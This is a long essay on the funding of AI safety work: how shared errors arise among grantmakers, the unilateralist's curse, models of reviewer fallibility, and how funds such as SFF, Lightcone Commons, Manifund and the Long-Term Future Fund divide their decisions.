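This resembles the information cascade among grantmakers. An outsider could see that dozens of respected organisations had accepted Bankman-Fried's grants, but not what doubts they had, and might have assumed that some of them had checked him carefully. Suppose 70 grantees investigated him independently, each with a 5% chance of discovering a serious problem. There would be a 97% chance that at least one would find it. But if each grantee assumed that another had looked, it might be that none would find it. A discovery would also protect the others only if the person who made it was willing to tell them.

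One commenter proposed that organisations with doubts about a donor should publish them when they accept the donor's money, so that taking it wouldn't look like an endorsement. The commenter added that MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder over the years, and had seen no sign that this reduced its chances of further grants. Publishing doubts seems less likely to work with a donor whose former colleagues were afraid to be named.

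### Was this a monoculture's mistake?

Bankman-Fried shared the movement's language and goals, which may have made people less suspicious of him. He also took its habit of reasoning about expected value to an extreme. A former employee recalled him saying that he had bet the whole company on FTX while thinking it had less than a 20% chance of success. Someone who cares only about expected value might defend such bets by arguing that the worst result is having nothing to give away.

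Another commenter pointed out the flaw in this argument, which is that a failed bet can leave people worse off than no bet. Suppose a bet has a 20% chance of producing $10bn for charity. If failure costs nothing, the bet is worth $2bn on average. If failure instead costs customers $8bn, the average result is a loss of $4.4bn, before counting the damage to everyone associated with the donor. People who had all learned to admire large gambles might all have overlooked that loss.

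But people in the movement didn't all think alike about this. Shortly before the collapse, Karnofsky had published a warning against pursuing effective altruism's core ideas without limits and called for more pluralism and moderation. Habryka's circle and the organisations that promoted Bankman-Fried came to opposite conclusions about his honesty. If everyone had drawn on exactly the same sources, the promoters would have heard the warnings too. The failure had more to do with information staying in one part of the network than with a belief everyone shared.

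FTX also fooled people outside effective altruism. Investors had valued it at $32bn. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, wrote off more than $200m, and Temasek, which invests for the government of Singapore, wrote off $275m. Both firms employ people to examine companies before investing, and both had their own money at stake. Stanford and ProPublica had no particular commitment to effective altruism either. The Block reports that FTX's former law firm and its auditor have agreed to pay $66m to settle customers' claims, though a settlement doesn't establish that either did anything wrong.

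People with very different beliefs made the same mistake, so it is hard to blame it mainly on effective altruist philosophy. That is a weaker defence for anyone who had heard from Alameda's former staff, because most outside investors probably hadn't. The investors also may not have judged FTX independently, since a firm that sees a famous rival invest may look less closely itself.

Before attributing the mistake to a monoculture, we would want to know whether effective altruists trusted Bankman-Fried more than outsiders with the same information did. Nobody seems to have measured this. Misjudging one man's character is also weak evidence about whether AI safety researchers share mistaken beliefs about timelines or alignment. Some people distrusted Bankman-Fried even though they agreed with his fund that AI was dangerous, and FTX's investors probably included some who had never thought about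 the question.

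## Would more independent grantmakers reduce shared error?

When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, only one other funder was large enough to take on many of its grantees. An obvious remedy is more large funders. In 2026 Jack Lewars, who runs a firm that advises wealthy donors, argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. The firm and a small global health fund that Lewars manages could both gain if donors spread their money more widely. Lewars declares this interest and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

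### What a second large funder could do

A second funder could correct the first one's mistakes. Suppose the evidence favours research over advocacy by 60 to 40. A lone funder might sensibly put nearly all its money into research, despite a 40% chance of being wrong. Another funder of similar size could hedge against that by funding advocacy. Lewars thinks people hedge this way better when they work in separate organisations than when they share a team or an office.

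More independent grantmakers would also give grantees other places to seek funding if their main funder lost its money or its reputation, and more bargaining power even if that never happened. Lewars compares the present situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, and judges concentration by whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder.

Different funders also suit different grants. Someone who wants $100,000 to test an idea needs a quick answer from a funder that tolerates failure, while a $100m grant justifies months of checking. Lewars would like small funders to start projects, medium-sized ones to help them grow, and the largest to expand those that work. Coefficient itself wants more funders, partly because some grantees need money from donors who share their politics.

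### When a second opinion helps

*Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a forum essay from 2022, compares grantmakers to antivirus programs. If two programs catch the same 90% of viruses, the second adds nothing. If each catches 90% but their failures are independent, together they catch 99%. The essay argues that effective altruism's grantmakers are too much like the first pair, because they live in the same places, know the same people and rely on the same signs of talent.

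Suppose each funder wrongly refuses 40% of good projects. If three funders make these mistakes independently, all three will refuse a good project only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. But suppose 30 of those 40 percentage points come from an assumption they share, such as that public campaigns always backfire. All three will then refuse the 30% of good projects that conflict with the assumption. Each funder also refuses a seventh of the remaining 70% for reasons of its own, which accounts for the other ten points. The chance that all three refuse a good project is

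0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302

| Funders that consider a good project | Chance that all refuse it |
|---|---|
| One | 40% |
| Three with independent errors | 6.4% |
| Three that share the assumption | 30.2% |
| Ten that share the assumption | 30.0% |
| Two that share it and one with independent errors | 12.6% |

Adding seven more funders with the same assumption barely lowers the failure rate, but replacing one of the three with an outsider that doesn't share it cuts the rate by more than half. The outsider can be worse at judging projects and still help. If it wrongly refused 60% of good projects, only 19% of good projects would be refused by all three funders.

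One reader of the antivirus essay similarly wanted funders to recruit people with different blind spots, such as people from other countries and academic fields, instead of hiring more grantmakers.

A second funder faces a harder choice than the first, because someone else has already refused many of its applicants for good reasons. Suppose the first funder receives 50 good applications and 50 poor ones, and funds 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. Three-quarters of its grants go to good projects, and 20 good applications and 40 poor ones remain. A second funder with the same skill and independent errors would then fund 12 good projects and 8 poor ones, so only 60% of its grants would go to good projects. Those grants may still be worthwhile, but a funder that doesn't know about the earlier refusals will expect better results than it gets.

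A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund describes such cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. One applicant wanted money for a line of research that looked new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the fund that it was already common there. The fund refused other applicants because of credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Other funders or private donors later supported many of the projects in these examples. Some donors said they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would have supported it, but in several cases the fund had already rejected it.

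But the same grantmaker describes being too cautious in another case. While they were looking into minor concerns about an applicant, another funder went ahead, apparently without making the same checks. The concerns seem to have been unjustified. In this case, having another funder saved a reasonable project from an unnecessary delay.

### The unilateralist's curse

More funders also means more chances for someone to fund a harmful project. In AI safety, a grant could pay for research that mostly makes AI more powerful, or for publishing a dangerous method. If each of ten funders has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving such a project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is

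1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

When any one of several people can go ahead with a project alone, the most optimistic person decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even if everyone wants the best for the world and nobody is biased. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, did so in 1859, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

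The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Adding independent people improves a group's average estimate, but it also pushes the highest estimate further above the truth.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50%.

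The curse is weakest when funders make the same mistakes. If all ten funders always reached the same verdict, they would approve the harmful project 5% of the time, the same as a single funder. When funders judge independently, a good project is more likely to get funded despite one funder's mistaken refusal, but a harmful project is also more likely to get funded.

### Three remedies and an objection

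Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the curse. The first is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may settle the disagreement. If that is impossible or doesn't work, the second is for each person to adjust for the curse privately, by asking before acting alone what the project is worth if everyone else's estimate is lower. If projects are worth zero on average and the errors in people's estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, each of four people should go ahead only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

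This extra caution has little downside in the model. It cuts the chance that any of the four approves the harmful project from about 50% to 9%. A project that is beneficial by one standard deviation still gets at least one approval 94% of the time, compared with nearly 100% without the adjustment.

The third remedy is to follow the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. That decision might come from existing rules, a vote, or each person's guess at how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety.

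Voting on every grant would remove most of the benefit of having several funders, because an unusual project would need a majority. Funders could instead vote only on projects that one of them considers dangerous, and remain free to support anything that others merely consider a waste of money. Blocking a project should still take a majority. If any one of ten funders could veto a safe project, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the project would be blocked about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

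Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that many people who acted against the wishes of their peers seem to have made the world better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed it. They say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much respect for authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to defend acting alone.

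Some AI safety funders already copy one another, so the same offsetting could happen among them. A rule that made them even more cautious about acting alone could then make things worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that conformity can help already powerful groups coordinate. A vote among funders would give no say to grantees or anyone else the project might affect.

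### Would a few funders who compare notes be safe?

Lewars takes the curse seriously but thinks it is a reason to have a handful of large, professional funders rather than one. Lewars estimates that the available money could support fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, who could talk to one another. A lone funder can also make a harmful grant, and it has no peer to dissuade it. One critic of Coefficient, for instance, thinks its grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight.

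Limiting the number of funders isn't enough by itself to keep harmful projects from being funded. If each funder independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 19% with four funders and 51% with fourteen. Most of the protection would have to come from funders talking to one another or from better decisions inside each fund.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out how to combine the decisions of fallible reviewers. If one approval is enough, an organisation accepts more bad projects, and if every reviewer must approve, it rejects more good ones. With two reviewers, one approval should be enough if the projects they disagree on are worth funding on average.

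Suppose each reviewer approves 60% of good projects and 5% of harmful ones. Two independent reviewers will disagree on 48% of the good projects and 9.5% of the harmful ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a disputed project is about five times as likely to be good as harmful. Funding projects with one approval is then better than requiring two, unless the damage from a harmful project is more than about five times the benefit of a good one. That could easily be true of a plan to publish a dangerous method, but not of most research into how models work.

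Sah and Stiglitz also found that several organisations that each review projects more than once can make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. With the approval rates above and independent errors, the results are:

| Arrangement | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, one reviewer | 60% | 5% |
| One funder, two reviewers who must agree | 36% | 0.3% |
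| Three funders, one reviewer each | 94% | 14% |
| Three funders, two reviewers each who must agree | 74% | 0.7% |
| Five funders, two reviewers each who must agree | 89% | 1.2% |
| Ten funders, one reviewer each | nearly 100% | 40% |

The last two arrangements use the same number of reviewers. Five funders with two reviewers each miss about a tenth of the good projects but fund far fewer of the harmful ones. This is a good argument for having a handful of professional funders, provided that the two reviewers at each funder judge projects separately. If the second reviewer always trusts the first, each funder effectively has one reviewer.

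Funders can also prevent harmful grants by comparing notes, but this brings back some of the correlation that adding funders was supposed to remove. If the most respected funder gives its verdict first, the others may follow it in an information cascade. They may also give more weight to one another's criticism than praise, and so reject unusual projects that one of them would have supported alone. AI safety funders already talk to one another. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell of Coefficient lists building relationships with other funders as part of the job.

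Funders could stay more independent if each wrote down a verdict before they talked, and if they then shared facts, such as evidence of faked data, before opinions. But the most useful facts are often hard to share. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund says that reasons for refusal may rest on private information, take time to write up, and embarrass applicants, which might deter some from applying. The grantmaker also worries that publishing refusals would lead other funders to reject the same applicants.

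Open Philanthropy tried something close to a vote in 2023. Cotra wanted to fund better measurements of what AI systems can do, but feared that these would also help developers build more powerful systems. To check for the unilateralist's curse, Cotra surveyed 47 people with years of experience in AI safety. Open Philanthropy went ahead after 30 people replied, of whom 25 thought the plan was good or leaned that way, one leaned against it, and four had no idea.

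The survey was a sensible precaution that took little effort, and it might have stopped a plan that most of the field considered harmful. It was weaker evidence that the plan was right, because a survey can't reveal an error that all the respondents share, even if they answer honestly. Cotra also chose whom to ask, the replies weren't anonymous, and Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field. One reader thought an independent party should have run the survey.

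### Who would run the new funds?

Experienced AI safety grantmakers are scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) says that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and Muehlhauser expects that money to sit unspent for another year if the role isn't filled. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that new money could take years to spend. But Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's author, so this adds little independent support.

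Critics in the comments doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too. Muehlhauser replied that much of Coefficient's work is harder to do quickly, because it involves deciding which organisations should exist and finding people to start them. Another commenter estimated that the field already had one grantmaker for every 28 people working on AI safety, and thought that should be enough. The estimate was rough, and the right number of grantmakers depends on how many new projects they are trying to create.

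Even if enough suitable people exist, an ambitious new fund would probably try to hire some of them from Coefficient. In August 2026 Manifund listed 13 staff at Longview and no more than eight at any other AI safety funder except Coefficient. Moving grantmakers between funds wouldn't add experience to the field or change their assumptions, though they would no longer need their old colleagues' approval.

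Graduates are easier to find. Muehlhauser named four people who did well after Coefficient hired them during or soon after university, but a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four hires are too few to show how similar Coefficient's staff are, but a new fund that recruited in the same way might share its blind spots. Lewars argues that not all talented candidates are already in or near effective altruism, and points to about 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Some of them know how to assess organisations, though they would need help to judge research on AI.

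Hiring by separate funds makes it less likely that all grantmakers will be poor, even when the funds recruit from the same pool. Sah and Stiglitz (1991) modelled what happens when bosses choose their own successors and staff in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*. Suppose a good boss picks a good grantmaker 80% of the time, and a poor boss does so 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of grantmakers will be good, whether one boss chooses all of them or each fund chooses its own. But the chance that five grantmakers will all be poor is 2.6% if one boss chooses them, and 0.4% if five separate funds choose one each. This advantage disappears if the new funds all ask the same person whom to hire.

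More funders would also duplicate more work. Several might investigate the same applicant, who would have to fill in several forms, and two might accidentally pay for the same thing. Warren Buffett avoided much of this duplication in 2006 by committing most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of setting up his own. Lewars thinks this was a mistake, because a second foundation of similar size would have brought a different judgment to the same problems.

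A new fund's early grants would probably be worse than Coefficient's, but finding a few excellent projects could make up for that. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding outstanding projects, not from close decisions about ordinary ones. If a new fund spent $9m on projects 20% less valuable than Coefficient's marginal grants and $1m on a project ten times as valuable as those grants, its $10m would do as much good as $17.2m in Coefficient's marginal grants. This holds only if nobody else would have funded the outstanding project, which is more likely if the new fund looks in different places.

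### Which kind of independence matters most?

Independent assumptions matter most for reducing shared error. In the example with three funders, the outsider helped because it didn't share the others' assumption, and it could have done so even if it had hired people from the same universities or relied on the same donor. Funders don't need to disagree about everything, but each should reach its views on the field's main cruxes by its own reasoning, which a funder that automatically disagrees with the others hasn't done.

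Independent information comes next, because people usually discover that an assumption is wrong through new evidence. A fund with contacts outside AI safety can learn things that its rivals' usual advisers don't know. But if all the funders are convinced that campaigns backfire, they may dismiss a successful campaign as luck.

Separate staff help only if they think or learn differently. Separate money does little to improve judgment, but it lets people act on judgments that the main funder rejects, as AISTOF did with technical research. It also protects grantees, as long as the donors' fortunes don't fall together. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its funding for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175m to $1bn. In *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, Lewars praised the gift but objected that effective altruism's two largest funders now depended on the same volatile source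 of money.

Before giving a new grantmaker a budget, a donor could test how much independence it would add. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers separately estimate the relative value of the same nine grants. A donor could similarly ask candidates to judge old applications, including ones that existing funders had refused, without telling them what happened next. The most useful candidate might be one who recognised good projects that the existing funders had missed, even if another candidate scored higher.

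## How have existing attempts to divide funding decisions worked?

Several AI safety funds already divide up their decisions. Some ask many people to recommend grants, some give people their own budgets, and some pool money from new donors. Most of these funds have brought in people who weren't already choosing grants. Fewer have brought in donors who weren't already funding AI safety, and it is hard to show that any has brought in assumptions that existing funders don't share.

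### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, has the most elaborate design. Its "S-process" starts with a small group of part-time evaluators called recommenders. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. For example, the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $100,000 for a less urgent conference.

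Software then gives each recommender a budget and spends the budgets in turns. On each turn, it puts a little of one recommender's money where the next dollar would do the most good, according to that recommender's curves. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, and these determine how much money each recommender directs. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves, the software runs again, and the donors can adjust the final amounts.

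Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each, and two projects could each use $300,000. All three recommenders rate the first project at 5 per dollar. One rates the second at 9, and the other two rate it at 0. The second project's average is 3, so a panel that funded projects by average rating would give all $300,000 to the first. In the S-process, the recommender who rated the second project at 9 gives it their $100,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says the system generally favours things that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

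The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results suggest that dividing recommenders into tracks makes a difference. Six recommenders worked in a main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each track recommended for each of 88 grants. Thirty of the grants, worth about $4.5m of the $34.3m total, got all their money from a single track. AI Safety Camp, for example, got all of its $200,000 from the Freedom Track.

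A track's recommenders may have liked a project but given it nothing because they had run out of money or saw that others had already given it enough. Even so, some of the thirty projects would probably have received less from a panel that had to agree.

The software also includes an artificial recommender that averages everyone's curves and so favours projects with broad support. It directed about 10% of the money in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

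### Budgets for forty people

SFF also gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. A Speculator can approve a grant in as little as a week, without waiting for the next round. If the round later produces a larger recommendation for the same applicant, SFF pays only the difference. If the recommendation is smaller, the applicant keeps the original grant.

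The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains how these budgets change. Suppose Alice has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders' curves imply that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. Tallinn decides what multiple of this value to add back to the budget. If he chooses three, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to spend. If the recommenders had valued the grant at only $5,000, she would have got back $15,000 and had $165,000.

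This gives Speculators quick feedback, which most grantmakers lack. But the feedback comes from other people's opinions a few months later, not from the project's results. A Speculator who backs an unpopular idea loses influence, even if the idea later proves right. Over several rounds, the budgets will tend to move towards people who are good at predicting the recommenders' views, so the forty Speculators may become less independent.

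Speculators and recommenders seem to agree about most of the money. Before the 2025 recommendations, SFF had paid out about $6.7m in Speculation Grants to organisations in that round, and only about 9% of it exceeded what the recommenders thought those organisations should get. The two groups may have agreed because both judge well or because they think alike. Recommenders may also have been reluctant to recommend less than an organisation had already received.

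Only applicants with a Speculation Grant are sure of entering a round, although a recommender can admit others. The Speculators therefore also act as a filter. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

### SFF's difficult year

In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended $63.13m for 115 grants, more than twice the top of its own estimate. Tallinn is paying $34.10m and Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, is paying $29.03m. Tallinn's share is almost the same as SFF's 2025 total, so practically all the growth came from Moskovitz. Another donor had already joined Tallinn in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, contributed about $1.5m to a round.

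Moskovitz already funded the field, but his joining the SFF round made funding decisions somewhat more independent. People outside Coefficient recommended how to spend $29m of his money, and projects that Coefficient had refused could apply for it. About half of the round's money went through the Freedom Track, which SFF had expected to direct $2m to $4m. The donors thus gave one group of recommenders much more weight than one would expect from the number of people taking part.

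The process went badly. One of the recommenders complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that applicants waited five months for an answer and that the work took far longer than the promised 30 hours. The critic had to glance through as many as 200 applications, probably read none in full, and found the software full of bugs. Some colleagues' curves clearly didn't match their beliefs. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7m, and that colleague changed them when the critic objected. Another recommender from the round endorsed the criticisms but thought the $1.7m limit made more sense in context.

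An SFF organiser replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications, and that Speculators had approved over $8m in April and May for applicants who couldn't wait. The critic still thought SFF did substantial good, and guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in four SFF rounds, agreed with the specific complaints but remained positive overall. He thought nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once. When evaluators are this rushed, they are more likely to rely on an applicant's reputation, which is information they share.

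The organisers also overruled some recommendations. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs SFF's rounds acknowledged in September that the company hadn't processed some of the grants evaluators recommended, and that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators. The company doesn't want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values, though an earlier Speculation Grant to him had already gone out.

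During the round, the company asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. It says that the panel could not approve or veto grants, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested otherwise. Asking for several opinions on potentially harmful grants is a reasonable response to the unilateralist's curse. But SFF had recommended money in 2025 for three of the panel's four publicly named members, so some of its grantees were advising it on other people's applications.

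Donors may refuse a grant, and any fund needs a way to stop harmful ones. But if one organiser or donor can exclude a whole type of work, having a dozen independent recommenders offers little protection against a mistake about it. The critic reported that SFF had tried to avoid funding a large share of advocacy projects, work that earlier critics accused the field's other funders of neglecting.

### Lightcone Commons

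Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who helped design SFF's process, launched a competing version in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons*, the launch announcement, invites anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to join. Each donor ranks projects and evaluators. When two donors choose the same project, they split the amount both would fund in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two donors have equal budgets, and one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

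Evaluators can concentrate on subjects they know without having to look at every application. No participant can block another's grant. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment, but the donor can then send the money directly. Donors can also appoint "direct grantors", who pay applicants immediately and get the money back from the first dollars the next round allots to the same project.

Two features could make the evaluators less independent. By default, they can see each other's rankings, which is how information cascades begin. They also receive a fee of 2% of the money donors give on their advice. An evaluator who directs $5m earns $100,000, and so has a financial reason to recommend what donors already like. But the fee also rewards evaluators for explaining themselves well and attracting new donors, so its overall effect could be good or bad.

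As of 1 November, Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45m in its first round but hadn't published a total or a list of grantees. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000. The launch announcement listed commitments of about $24m, including $10m from Tallinn on condition that others matched it, about $5m from Moskovitz, and at least $5m from two anonymous donors. Nobody has said publicly who is providing the other $21m or so, which could come from new donors or from larger gifts by Tallinn and Moskovitz.

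### What regranting has achieved

In regranting, a donor gives several people separate budgets and lets each make grants alone. Unlike SFF's recommenders, regrantors don't have to rank a common pool of applications or persuade a panel, so they can fund someone they met last week. The FTX Future Fund's programme worked this way.

On Manifund, which started in 2023, applicants post proposals publicly, and regrantors or ordinary donors can fund them within days. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund that aims to decide within a week. By its September update, the fund had given $140,000 to five projects. Manifund handled about $7m in the first ten months of 2026, but nearly $2.8m of that passed through the account of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), so the number of donors and regrantors overstates how widely control of the money is shared.

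We don't have a systematic evaluation of what either programme's grants achieved. The Future Fund collapsed before many of its grantees could finish. Manifund would be easier to evaluate than most funds because its proposals are public, so anyone can read what an applicant promised and check what happened.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known place for individuals with early ideas to ask for money. Most of its managers worked on AI safety and chose grants part-time. In 2023 it tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, one of its main donors. For a limited period, Open Philanthropy gave the fund two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a cap.

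Open Philanthropy's matching gave the fund's other donors more influence, since a donor who lost confidence in the fund and withheld $1,000 would cost it $3,000, including the lost match. Matching did less to diversify the fund's income, because two-thirds of the money raised this way still came from Open Philanthropy.

The fund gave away about $5m to $6m a year until 2024. For 2025, its database lists 20 grants worth $1.2m in total, compared with between 100 and 200 grants a year before. The fund had been short of money in 2023, but that doesn't explain why it gave so little later. When its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, it still had about $3.7m, more than it had given away since the start of 2025.

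*Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives other reasons. The managers had found work that seemed more useful to them, and their host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, faced legal and reputational risks from some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. The manager who wrote the announcement had gradually begun to consider only grants that the host could easily handle. An institution can therefore narrow its grantmakers' choices without changing their opinions. The manager thought the policy was reasonable for the host, and expected the replacement fund to have better procedures.

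That replacement is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $0.9m of the old fund's money. It hadn't published any grants by 1 November. Most of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, where the old managers help decide how to spend it. They didn't give the new fund the old name because they thought the old fund's record belonged to particular people, and donors should judge the new team on its own results.

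### New money from Europe

Two European funds are the most likely to have brought in new donors. One is the Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister organisation, which pools money from donors in several countries. It concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy.

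This rule protects Astralis from one obvious conflict of interest when it funds people who scrutinise AI companies, which it may do more often. It doesn't seem to exclude donors who own shares in those companies, so Astralis's donors could still lose money in the same crash as other funders' donors.

The GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin, has one main donor, Jan Beckers. In September 2026 he committed €50m over three to seven years, or between €7m and €17m a year. His sister Lisa Beckers runs the foundation behind the fund. Anyone can apply with a one- to three-page proposal, and the fund aims to respond within 21 days. But Astralis doesn't take unsolicited applications.

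Both funds are too new to judge by their results, but their early choices overlap with SFF's. Manifund names three organisations that Astralis supports. Two of them, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, also received SFF recommendations in 2025. GTR's foundation has supported Apollo Research, which received SFF money in 2023. A few shared grantees are weak evidence of shared assumptions, since good organisations should attract several funders, but they show that a new donor doesn't always fund new projects.

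### The same donors and advisers

Tallinn's money reaches applicants by several routes. Besides funding SFF and Lightcone Commons, he was the largest donor to Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka also helped to run. He gave the Long-Term Future Fund a total of about $760,000 through SFF and Lightspeed in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names him and Schmidt Sciences among the supporters of a research fund that four leading AI companies set up.

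The decision-makers overlap even more. Five of the fifteen evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons are also SFF Speculators: Habryka, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Scott Alexander was an SFF recommender in 2024, Caleb Parikh headed the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lundin runs its replacement. So at least eight of the fifteen have made or recommended grants for one of these other funds. SFF's recommenders also overlap from year to year. Three of the six named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again the next year.

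Some of these people also run organisations that need grants. SFF recommended $1.3m for Habryka's organisation in 2025 and $1.6m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. Even if they are barred from recommending money for their own employers, they may hesitate to criticise colleagues who will soon assess those employers.

Schmidt Sciences takes advice from a similar group of people. Besides Cotra and AISTOF's JueYan Zhang, the advisers to its AI safety programme are Percy Liang, Yonadav Shavit and Mark Greaves, a Schmidt vice-president. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Consulting experienced people makes sense, but when funds share advisers, one adviser's mistake can affect several funds that look separate to an applicant.

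| Fund | New donors? | New decision-makers? | New assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Tallinn originally, but most of the growth in 2026 came from Moskovitz | Yes, through recommenders and Speculators | Some, since its tracks chose different projects |
| Lightcone Commons | Possibly, including two anonymous donors | Some, but at least eight of fifteen had decided elsewhere | No results to judge by |
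| Manifund | Some small donors | Yes, its regrantors | Depends on the regrantor |
| Transformative AI Fund | Not yet clear | A new head, who also evaluates for Lightcone Commons | No published grants |
| Astralis | Yes, more than a dozen | Yes | Some, in its focus on Europe and Asia |
| GTR | Yes, Beckers | Yes | Not yet clear |

### Have they funded good work that others refused?

Nobody has shown that a fund with any of these designs paid for a project that other funders had considered and refused, and that the project turned out well. Funders seldom publish refusals, and few check their grants' results in a way that outsiders can compare. AISTOF's early technical grants come closest, because Coefficient later changed its mind about that kind of work, but we don't know whether Coefficient had turned down the same projects.

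Mowshowitz warns that new donors who rely on bureaucratic regranting organisations will get "correlated mistakes" and miss strange or small opportunities. SFF's S-process is a plausible remedy, since one enthusiast is enough to get an idea funded. But an idea with only one enthusiast may be a neglected opportunity or a bad idea, and we can only learn from the results which kind SFF has mostly been funding.

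A small 2026 experiment could provide some of the missing evidence. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1m from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got none of the $1m. Some of those will have found another funder. In two years, reviewers who don't know who funded each project could compare the results of the endorsed projects that didn't receive this money with those of the 33 that did.

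## Will money from AI companies make funding more independent?

Astralis and GTR have brought new donors into AI safety, but together they expect to give only about $110m in 2026. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November created potential donors who could give far more. Their money could end the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, or it could tie the field to the companies whose risks it studies.

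### Pledged, sellable and paid

Anthropic sold shares to the public for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5tn, and trading began on 19 November. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes where the charitable money would come from and what could delay it. The table values each source at the 23 November price, using TechCrunch's estimates for the employees' pledges and the company's match.

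| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | What has to happen before charities get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | Anthropic has to choose recipients and a timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21bn | Many employees have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares |
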